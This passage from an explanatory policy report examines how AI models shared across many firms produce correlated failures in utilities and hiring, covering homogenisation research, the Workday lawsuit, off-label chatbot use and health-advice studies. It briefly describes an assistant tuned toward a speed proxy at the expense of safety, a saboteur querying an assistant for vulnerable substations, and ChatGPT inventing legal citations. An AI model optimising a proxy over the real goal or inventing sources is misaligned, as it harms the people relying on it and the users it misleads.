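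There is much less evidence of harm to essential services. Reports of the September outages describe people losing access to chatbots and coding tools, not power cuts or closed hospitals. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) did not count a July 2026 ChatGPT outage as a disruption of critical infrastructure, though an AI system generated that assessment and it is not the OECD's official view. The nearest case is in transport. PYMNTS reports that dozens of Baidu's robotaxis in China temporarily stopped working while in use, and that the government reportedly suspended new licences for such vehicles. It is unclear whether a driving model, a network or something else failed.

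A regulator can therefore learn a good deal from these outages about the 170 silent assistants, but little about the 120 that give wrong advice. Users complain within minutes when a service goes down, but they don't complain about wrong advice that sounds right.

### Several vendors or one fix

Buying from several suppliers is the standard protection against an outage, and it works when the suppliers are independent of each other. It would have helped less than usual on 3 September. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* notes that companies using several AI providers can still have trouble when those providers fail on the same morning.

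If the suppliers share a model, using several of them gives no protection against that model's faults. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) makes this argument about insurers, who could use foundation models to read claims and inspect photographs of buildings. If a shared model misjudges one type of construction, several insurers could set aside too little money for those buildings. Switching to another vendor does not help if the new vendor uses the same model. Blier-Wong recommends a fallback that does not depend on the model, such as a conventional calculation from the insurer's own structured data. The old alarm panel serves the same purpose for utilities.

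The same paper contains the best argument for sharing a model. When the provider fixes a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits, and the insurers also share the cost of development. In the utilities example, suppose 120 control rooms use model A and one cold spell exposes its fault in all of them. Once the supplier corrects it, the fault is gone everywhere. If the control rooms instead used ten models, 12 on each, and every model had a different fault, ten separate incidents would have to occur before the ten suppliers had corrected them all.

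Both arrangements produce 120 failures in total. Which is worse depends on how many the region can handle in one night. If neighbouring utilities can lend repair crews to 12 districts but not to 120, ten small incidents are far better than one large one. If any single failure could kill people, a regulator might care more about how quickly each fault is fixed. The argument for sharing also depends on someone finding the fault early, ideally in a test, and on vendors installing the correction promptly.

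A correct update to a shared model can still cause problems if many firms act on it at once. In Blier-Wong's example, an update correctly raises the estimated flood risk in one region, and several insurers might then reduce their cover there at the same time. He also cautions that sharing a model may not lead to identical decisions, because insurers have different customers and adapt the model with their own data. To test this, he proposes comparing a shared model with separately trained ones on the same portfolios, then repeating the comparison after each insurer has adapted the shared model to its own claims. A regulator could run the same experiment with the four vendors' versions of model A.

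### Who can see the whole map

No utility can map all the dependencies, because those beyond its vendor are set out in other companies' contracts. Someone with authority over all these companies, or a commercial relationship with many of them, has to gather the information.

Financial supervisors in the European Union have gone furthest in tracing shared suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors behind critical functions. Supervisors combine the registers, identify the suppliers on which the sector depends most, and oversee them directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The registers may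 therefore show more readily that firms share a cloud provider than that they share an AI model.

The United Kingdom has a similar regime for companies that provide services to the financial sector, which it calls "critical third parties". The Treasury decides which companies it covers, and the financial regulators then set requirements for them and can investigate them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies.

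Neither regime covers water companies. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires energy and water operators to manage the security of their supply chains, but each operator examines its own suppliers, and the directive does not create a combined register like DORA's.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The principles advise operators to understand what AI their vendors have built in, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework similarly calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI systems from third parties. Both documents are voluntary, and although they would help a utility choose a better fallback, they do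 not require utilities to report which model they use.

Insurers could fill some of the gap. A company that insures 80 of the utilities against interruptions has a strong financial reason to ask each of them which model its assistant runs on, because one fault could produce 80 claims in a week. It could charge a utility more if its fallback uses the same model. But an insurer would learn only about its own customers, and if it uses a foundation model to assess them, it may depend on the same model they do.

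An attacker could also use a complete map to find the component that reaches the most control rooms. The regulator would have to restrict access to the details and give each utility only the summary facts that concern it, such as that 119 others use the same model and that its proposed fallback runs in the same cloud region.

The map also goes out of date quickly. Suppliers change models between annual returns, and Blier-Wong notes that a provider can alter how much computation a model uses for each answer without changing the version name customers see. The regulator would need notice of each significant change to the alarm assistants before it reaches the control rooms, and the right to delay it when snow is forecast.

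## Testing for bias that repeats across a population

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of the qualified people who apply to them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, they make the same mistakes, and 20 per cent of qualified applicants get no offers.

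Whether these employers make independent mistakes or share a model, an auditor who examined any one of them would find a 20 per cent error rate, and the average qualified applicant would get eight offers out of ten. If the mistakes are independent, more than 99 per cent of qualified applicants get at least five offers, but if the employers share a model, 80 per cent get ten offers and 20 per cent get none.

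Comparing acceptance rates between groups may not reveal that the same people are being rejected by every employer. Suppose ten employers use the same model, which wrongly rejects 25 per cent of qualified women and 15 per cent of qualified men. The women's acceptance rate is then 75 ÷ 85, or 88 per cent, of the men's. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in American employment law, treats a ratio below 80 per cent as a sign of discrimination. Each employer would therefore pass, even though all ten would reject the same quarter of qualified women.

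The alarm assistant is a different case, because a household cannot apply to ten utilities. Its bias causes a small disadvantage in many cities, which an audit of one utility can miss because it has too little data. Suppose each utility repairs 200 faults a year in poorer districts and 200 elsewhere, and repairs in the poorer districts take five minutes longer on average. If repair times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the standard error of that difference is 6 minutes, so one utility could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. Across all 120 utilities, the standard error falls to about 0.55 minutes, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

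### Measures for one system and for the whole set

An ordinary audit measures a system's failure rate, either for everyone or for each group. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a measure for several systems together in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They call it systemic failure when every system fails the same person, and they compare how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently:

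homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (f<sub>1</sub> × f<sub>2</sub> × … × f<sub>k</sub>)

f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>k</sub> are the failure rates of the k systems. A ratio of 1 is what we would expect if the systems failed independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail the same people. For the ten employers using one model, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 2 million. Because the ratio becomes enormous when there are many systems, an assessor should always report the systemic failure rate beside it.

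The measure requires records that follow each person from one system to the next. Where these do not exist, Bommasani and colleagues multiply each group's failure rates instead, then average across groups or use the worst-off group. This version can miss a great deal. Suppose three employers share the model above, and half of the qualified applicants are women. The individual measure is 0.2 ÷ 0.008, or 25, but the group measure is only about 1.2 on average and about 2 for women.

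Both versions depend on what counts as a failure. An assessor can count wrong decisions, which requires knowing who was qualified, or count all rejections. Some people are rightly rejected everywhere, such as those who apply for lawyers' jobs without having passed the bar exam, so a high rate of universal rejection does not by itself prove unfairness.

### Evidence that systems fail the same people

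Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data increases systemic failure. In one experiment, they used American census records to train three models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty threshold, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on different people's records. Across this and two other datasets, error rates were almost the same either way, but models that shared records generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and systemic failures were rare enough for the results to fluctuate. In the census data, the overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, for which the measure of overlap stayed close to 1.

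Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. The researchers trained models to judge whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces. Models trained only on those photographs failed the same people more often than models adapted from CLIP, a foundation model for images, did. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that CLIP's broader training made the adapted models less likely to learn quirks of the photographs. Among the adapted models, failures overlapped more when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained all of it. An assessor therefore needs to know both which foundation model vendors share and how each vendor adapts it.

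*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses data from an earlier audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit ran three systems on each of eleven datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The table shows five of the datasets, and its expected rate is the product of the three systems' error rates.

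| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected rate of all three failing | Observed rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | About 260 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
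| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

The ratio is highest for spoken commands partly because the systems make so few errors that independent failures would almost never coincide. Toups and colleagues also found that the systemic failure rate was often about half the best system's error rate, so if the best system fails on a case, there is roughly an even chance that the other two fail as well.

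Better systems did not help these cases much. Amazon cut its error rate on the takeaway reviews by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both competitors got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that both got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not change. Across all the improvements, cases that both competitors failed made up 27 per cent of the errors a system could have corrected but only 10 per cent of those it did correct.

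The same researchers compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. On the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The dermatologists' joint decisions did not differ significantly by skin tone, but their decisions were more alike overall than the models'. Replacing a shared model with people therefore does not guarantee varied decisions.

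Some cases may simply be hard, as Jo and colleagues argue about studies of language models. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty explains part of the overlap. For difficulty to explain all of it, about a quarter of the cases would need error rates around 3.5 times the average, which they consider extreme. They also argue that the cause doesn't matter to someone whom every system rejects.

There is little direct evidence about language models that screen job applicants. The closest evidence is the labour-market simulation by Kim and colleagues, which does not show whether one group of applicants fared worse than another.

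### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Employers can lose from a shared algorithm too, even when it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces and no unexpected shock makes it fail, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, each firm ranks applicants with either a common algorithm or its own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Firms then take turns hiring their highest-ranked applicant still available.

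Suppose two firms each hire one person from three applicants, one of whom is much better than the others. The firms hire in random order and care only about getting her. These invented figures describe where each method ranks her:

- A recruiter ranks her first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and third 20 per cent.
- The algorithm ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent.

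If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices. One of the firms gets the best applicant 80 per cent of the time, so each has a 40 per cent chance.

If both use recruiters, the first firm finds her 50 per cent of the time. If it hires someone else, the second firm's recruiter chooses between her and the one other remaining applicant. That recruiter picks her if she is first on their list, or if she is second and the first firm has already hired the person above her. The chance of this is 50 per cent plus half of 30 per cent, or 65 per cent. Together the firms find her 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5 per cent of the time, which gives each firm a 41.25 per cent chance.

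Both firms would therefore do better with recruiters, but neither has a reason to switch back alone:

| This firm's chance of hiring the best applicant | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 41.25% | 38% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up at 40 per cent. The loss arises because, when the algorithm's first choice is wrong, its second is right only half the time, whereas an independent recruiter would be right 65 per cent of the time.

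This outcome is not inevitable. If the algorithm ranked the best applicant first 70 per cent of the time and second 20 per cent, each firm would have a 45 per cent chance of hiring that applicant, and both would gain from sharing the algorithm. Whether sharing helps depends on how good the algorithm's lower-ranked choices are once competitors have hired the higher-ranked ones, which an accuracy test at one firm would not measure.

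### Why some applicants gain

The ten-employer example does not limit the number of jobs. In most labour markets, an employer that wrongly rejects one qualified person hires another, so a shared model affects who is unemployed more than how many people are unemployed. Peng and Garg (2024) studied markets of this kind, in which applicants also have preferences among employers. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because people who receive offers have more power to choose.

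In a simple example, two firms have one job each and many applicants, half of whom prefer one firm and half the other. Two people are hired whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. With a shared ranking, both firms want the same person, who takes the job she prefers. The next person on the list gets the remaining job, which he prefers half the time, so on average 75 per cent of the people hired get the job they prefer. If the firms have separate rankings and choose different people, each person gets one offer, and on average only 50 per cent get the job they prefer.

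The drawback of a shared model is that an applicant's outcomes vary more. Cohen and colleagues describe Peng and Garg's finding as a disproportionate increase in the variance of outcomes for high-risk individuals. In the ten-employer example, a qualified applicant can expect eight offers either way, but the standard deviation is about 1.3 offers with independent decisions and 4 with a shared model. Someone with savings might accept that risk for a better choice of employers, whereas someone who urgently needs any job would prefer ten separate decisions.

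A shared model also reduces the advantage of people who can send dozens of applications, since each extra application gets the same answer. An assessor who reported only the average effect on applicants would miss both this benefit and the risk to people the model rejects.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco is testing how American law treats hiring tools that one supplier provides to many employers. Derek Mobley says companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and three other named plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

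The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she found the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday had speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (order reproduced in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). More than 15,000 people have since joined.

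In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed even for applicants outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday developed and ran the tools from California, according to Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In September they asked to represent everyone affected, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday opposed that request and also asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

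Much of the dispute is about whether Workday's screening software is one tool or many. According to Duane Morris's summary of their motion, the plaintiffs contend that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers. They can rely on disparate impact, the principle that a practice may be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. Workday replies that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. It also says that most customers never used one of the three and that recruiters make the decisions.

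An assessor could run the same applications through the tools with each employer's settings and measure how often the results match. If the settings change the rankings substantially, an applicant has something closer to a separate chance with each employer, at least until recruiters start to rely on the scores in similar ways.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will describe rejections from both kinds of employer even if one kind rejects more older people. A better test would compare outcomes by age for all applicants before and after each employer switched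 the feature on. Workday says that the data disclosed in the case contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse them.

### Audits, variation and appeals

An ecosystem-level audit tests a whole set of systems on the same people. Toups and colleagues note that a single company often cannot see other companies' decisions and has little incentive to act alone. A regulator would need to organise the audit, or a vendor could run one across its own customers.

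A small sample may be enough to detect a strong overlap. If a regulator sent 1,000 qualified people's CVs through ten systems, each with a 20 per cent error rate, independent mistakes would lead all ten to reject the same person in only about one such test in 10,000. Finding 50 unanimous rejections would mean that the systems share a weakness or that those 50 CVs are hard to judge. The sample of systems should include several designs because, as Jo and colleagues found, a weakness that all the systems share can look like a set of difficult cases. The audit doesn't reduce the systems' accuracy, but the regulator would need access to confidential systems and agreement on who is qualified.

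A vendor could reduce the overlap by giving each employer a model trained on a separate part of its data. If each model had an independent 20 per cent chance of rejecting a particular qualified applicant, two models would both reject her 4 per cent of the time, and three would all reject her 0.8 per cent of the time. But models trained on less data are usually less accurate, so the 20 per cent would probably rise. Training several models on the same data with different random settings avoids this loss of accuracy, but it cannot make up for a small group missing from the data. If the chance that such a group is missing is 37 per cent, as it was for the cold-spell alarms, cutting it to 1 per cent would take about 4.6 times as many records.

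Employers could also interview some rejected applicants at random. Suppose that ten employers share the model and each independently interviews 10 per cent of the people it rejects. The chance that a wrongly rejected applicant gets no interview anywhere falls to 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, and the systemic failure rate falls from 20 to 7 per cent. If one in five rejected applicants is qualified, each employer holds five extra interviews for every qualified person it finds. Two people with identical CVs could also be treated differently, which is hard to justify to the one who isn't interviewed. But employers would learn how often the model wrongly rejects people.

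An appeal should go to someone who has not seen the model's score, or to a system that does not share its data, because re-running the same model would usually repeat the mistake. Human review is slower and less consistent, and its effect depends heavily on how many people appeal. If 30 per cent of wrongly rejected applicants appeal and reviewers correct 60 per cent of those decisions, the error rate at one employer falls only from 20 to 16.4 per cent. Few people may appeal, because many applicants do not know that employers use AI. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts gave the same reason for the small number of lawsuits. Automatically reviewing a random sample of rejections would reach people who never complain.

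All of these measures depend on data that employers and vendors often lack. They may not record applicants' age, race or disability, and privacy rules can make it difficult to link the applications one person sends to different employers. Logs may not show whether a feature scored a particular application or which version of the model it used. The hardest information to get is how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because employers observe only the people they hire. A regulator could begin with volunteers who share their CVs, personal details and results from several employers. It should recruit them before they apply, because people who have already been rejected may be more likely to volunteer.

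## Finding high-impact uses the developer did not intend

Employers use the hiring tools that Workday sells. A manager could also paste 50 CVs into a chatbot that their employer bought for writing emails and ask it to pick the best five. This is off-label use, meaning use of an AI system for a purpose its developer did not intend or test for. The term comes from medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a drug for a condition not on its approved label.

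Off-label use is use for a purpose the developer did not intend, malicious misuse is use meant to cause harm, and a malfunction is a failure of the system to work correctly. An operator who asks the alarm assistant to write a public notice is using it off-label, even if she means well and the notice is perfect. A contractor who asks which substations have no backup supply, so that he can sabotage them, is misusing the assistant maliciously, even if it answers accurately. When the assistant misreads a cold-spell alarm, it malfunctions while doing the job the vendor sold it for.

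One accident can involve more than one of these, but they need different remedies. The supplier can retrain a model that makes mistakes or close a saboteur's account. Neither remedy addresses a conscientious operator who uses the assistant for something the developer did not intend because it saves her an hour.

For most products, a team can limit its search to the intended purpose, because a product such as a pump controller can do little else. But Model A can draft, translate, calculate or give advice on almost anything, and the alarm assistant keeps most of those abilities unless its vendor removes them. Operators can type any request they like, even though the manual may describe a single purpose.

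### Listing uses and misuses

Barrett and colleagues' 2022 guidance gives a procedure for finding unintended high-impact uses. The developer starts with the intended use and adds other beneficial uses, including any that customers might attempt without asking. It can find these by brainstorming, reading about other AI systems and looking at how competitors use similar ones.

The team then lists misuse cases, which may be malicious or accidental. An authorised user who does something harmful with the system counts as an "adversary", whatever her motive. Barrett and colleagues treat the two kinds of misuse together partly because one safeguard can work against both. For example, software that accepts only inputs in an expected form blocks some attacks and some mistakes. For each case, the team records whether someone could attack the AI system or use it to attack something else. The organisation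 should also give staff and outsiders a way to report misuse, and protect people who report it.

Security staff working alone would probably miss many of these uses, so the guidance calls for people from product development, operations, user experience, policy and ethics, and for marketing and sales staff to help find beneficial uses. For example, a salesperson may be the first to hear a customer ask whether the alarm assistant can write other documents. In their 2025 profile for foundation models, Barrett and colleagues add legal staff and outside participants, and suggest social scientists and historians for high-impact scenarios. They expect developers to complete this step even for a model with no specific intended purpose.

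For each plausible beneficial use, the organisation decides whether to allow it, forbid it or allow it under conditions, and tells users its decision. Some uses will need their own risk assessment first. Misuse cases go into the risk register. The team looks for beneficial uses during planning and design at the latest, and for misuses at every stage until the system is retired. It repeats the exercise, like the wider risk assessment, at milestones and at least once a year.

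### An alarm assistant that writes switching orders

Before a crew works on a power line, the control room issues a switching order, which lists in sequence the switches the crew must open, lock and earth. Suppose operators at 40 of the 120 utilities start asking the alarm assistant to draft these orders, some also ask it for public safety notices, and nobody tells the vendors.

The table rates one plausible error in each use on the impact scale from Barrett and colleagues' 2022 guidance. The ratings and decisions are illustrative.

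| Use | Kind of use | Plausible harm | Impact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on an alarm | Intended | A crew goes to the wrong pump. | Low | Allow |
| Summarising the night's log | Off-label, beneficial | The summary leaves out a minor repair. | Low | Allow |
| Drafting a public safety notice | Off-label, beneficial | Residents boil water that contains nitrate, which boiling concentrates, and an infant dies. | High | Restrict to templates that a water-quality specialist has approved |
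| Drafting a switching order | Off-label, beneficial | The order leaves a line live, and an electrician dies. | High | Forbid until the vendor has assessed it |
| Finding substations with no backup | Malicious | A correct answer helps a saboteur cut power to a hospital. | High | Remove the data from the assistant |

The assistant as a whole already rates Very high, because 40 control rooms could receive the same bad advice on one night. But a utility that considered only typical errors in its own control room could reasonably have rated it Low. That rating rises to High when an operator first uses the assistant to draft a switching order, even though model A has not changed.

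The existing safeguards do not cover the new use either. The vendor tested the assistant on alarm records, which contain no switching orders. The old alarm panel can reveal bad advice about a pump, but not a missing step in a switching order. The remaining safeguard is the engineer who checks the draft.

Suppose each of the 40 utilities issues 1,000 orders a year, one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, and engineers catch 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. Two dangerous orders a year would then reach crews across the region, but any one utility would expect only one every 20 years. If engineers come to trust the drafts and catch only 80 per cent, the regional figure rises to eight a year. Each utility would still expect only one every five years, so it would be slow to discover the problem from its own accident log.

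### Foreseeable misuse under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any use outside that purpose, malicious or not, that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Using a fluent assistant for switching orders would probably qualify, since a vendor can foresee that a busy operator will ask it for help with paperwork. Barrett and colleagues' 2022 procedure is broader because it also covers beneficial uses and does not limit misuse to what is reasonably foreseeable.

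The distinction affects which systems count as high-risk and so carry heavier duties. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). But if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), the draft treats high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Wilson Sonsini adds that a broad disclaimer is not enough to avoid this. A vendor that advertises "an assistant for everything in the control room" could therefore have heavier duties than one that sells alarm advice,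 even if both products run on model A.

The duties can also move to the customer. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is then treated as its provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the hypothetical example of a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft's terms forbid it. If drafting switching orders is a high-risk use, a utility that told its staff to use an AI system for it could also become the provider. Having an engineer check every order would not change this, because human involvement does not affect the classification under the draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

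### How people actually use general chatbots

Medical advice is the best-documented example. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its policies to prohibit using its tools for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is involved. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. One in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people did so every day. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations took place outside clinic hours, when a professional is least likely to be involved.

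Some of those messages were about insurance or paperwork, so not all of them would have broken the rule. But the numbers were too large for OpenAI to treat health as a marginal use. On 7 January it made health an intended use by launching ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records. Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* that health was already among the most popular uses.

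For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers from 1 to 7 for safety, and they counted a conversation as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or below. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6 per cent in Nigeria to 26.3 per cent in Pakistan.

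They then repeated the scoring, giving Gemini the health facts each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. Fitness conversations had looked among the safest, but they became some of the riskiest when Gemini was given the user's conditions. A developer that tested only invented questions with no user history would miss these risks.

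The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The volunteers were not a representative sample, no clinician scored the answers, and the study measured risk rather than actual injuries. Scoring each conversation by its worst answer also makes long conversations look more dangerous. One of the researchers read 400 conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk, but this check could not show how many risky answers Gemini had missed.

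People also use chatbots for psychological support. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 17.2 per cent of the health conversations in Brazil and 1.8 per cent in Nigeria. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits from people who say relatives harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT. Courts would have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed.

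Broader usage studies are less helpful for finding dangerous uses because their categories are wide. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a 2025 study by OpenAI in which practical guidance, which could mean a recipe or a drug dose, made up 28.3 per cent of conversations, writing 28.1 per cent and information-seeking 21.3 per cent. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers the same volunteers as the health study, most use was personal in all four countries. Conversations that combined a personal disclosure with a request had grown to at least a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on personal accounts.

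Lawyers have also put AI to off-label use. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a general chatbot, not a legal database. A rule requiring a licensed professional would not have prevented this, because the lawyers who failed to check the citations were licensed.

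The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November prohibits national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has approved them. OpenAI's public usage data could not show how often organisations comply, because *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals usually manage and excludes enterprise accounts.

### Why a list of uses falls short

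The Stanford researchers warned that no list covers every use, and that still holds. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8 per cent after the company released an image model in April 2026. A list of uses from March would have needed revising within weeks, well before an annual review.

Developers also lose track of how their models are used when other companies build products on them. OpenAI once required companies to register their applications, but the changelog of its *Usage policies* records that it dropped this requirement in November 2022 and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. It now requires approval for services that give others direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications that use a model in their features. If model A's supplier had the same rule, the alarm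 vendors would not need its approval. The supplier might see a request for a switching order without knowing that it came from a working control room.

Terms of use can change without changing how people use a tool. After the October 2025 update, users could still ask OpenAI's tools for medical and legal advice, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. The November 2026 version matches actual use more closely. It applies the licensed-advice rule to those who build or offer tools for others, so a patient who asks about her own symptoms no longer seems to break it. It also prohibits automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review. Using a model to draft switching orders would comply as long as an engineer reviewed each one, however quickly.

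### Monitoring, staged access and capability tests

The vendors could monitor what operators ask. If one request in 10,000 is for a switching order, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random requests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. She would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. An automated filter could read everything, but if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary requests, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every actual request for a switching order. Monitoring works much better when someone already knows what to look for, so it complements the list of uses but cannot replace it.

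Staged access, which Barrett and colleagues recommend in the 2025 profile, limits how many people an unexpected use can harm, but it is less reliable for discovering such uses. If each control room has a 2 per cent chance per month of starting to draft switching orders with the assistant, a one-month trial in six control rooms would have an 11 per cent chance of revealing the practice, and a six-month trial 52 per cent. Operators may also be more careful during a trial and start improvising only when the assistant has become familiar.

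A supplier that tests a model by capability does not have to guess how it will be used, and probabilistic risk assessment for AI builds on the same idea. Model A's supplier could test how often the model drops or reorders a step when it rewrites a safety procedure. The result would be relevant to switching orders, surgical checklists and aircraft maintenance, even if the supplier had thought of none of them. But the health study suggests that testing the model alone would understate the risk, because the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another, and a supplier cannot know details such as which power lines are live in a particular town.

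A vendor could also replace free typing with a few buttons for questions about alarms. This would stop most unintended uses of the assistant, including harmless ones such as the log summary. But some operators would probably use a chatbot on their own phones instead, where neither the vendor nor the utility could see what they asked.

### How much a developer should answer for

Developers object that they cannot be responsible for everything people do with a general tool. OpenAI's healthcare report makes a related argument about medical devices, calling it "neither feasible nor necessary" to test an AI device on every potential disease. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong says users bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer.

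The objection is convincing for rare uses that nobody reported, but much weaker for a use that millions of people make every day and that appears in the developer's own data. The procedure also does not require a developer to test every use in depth, since most entries on the list need only a quick decision.

The 2025 Berkeley profile offers a sensible way to divide the work. Each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. Model A's supplier can run the test on safety procedures and publish the results. The vendors can look for unusual requests and change what the assistant accepts. Only the utility can compare a draft with the actual network, and it can also ask the night shift what they use the assistant for. It should promise not to punish anyone for their answer, because operators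 who use the assistant to draft switching orders would otherwise have a good reason not to mention it.

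## Checking whether a system optimises the wrong measure

The alarm assistant can also cause harm when operators use it as its vendor intended, nobody attacks it and nothing in it breaks. This can happen if the vendor has tuned it towards a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what the utility wants. Utilities want fewer accidents, but serious accidents are so rare that a vendor might wait years to learn whether a new version had prevented any, whereas the vendor can count closed alarms every hour.

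Proxies are useful because they usually rise and fall with the goal. For example, a control room that closes alarms quickly probably has staff who understand them. But a vendor that tunes hard for speed will run out of changes that improve both speed and safety, then start finding changes that improve speed but reduce safety, which also raise the score.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

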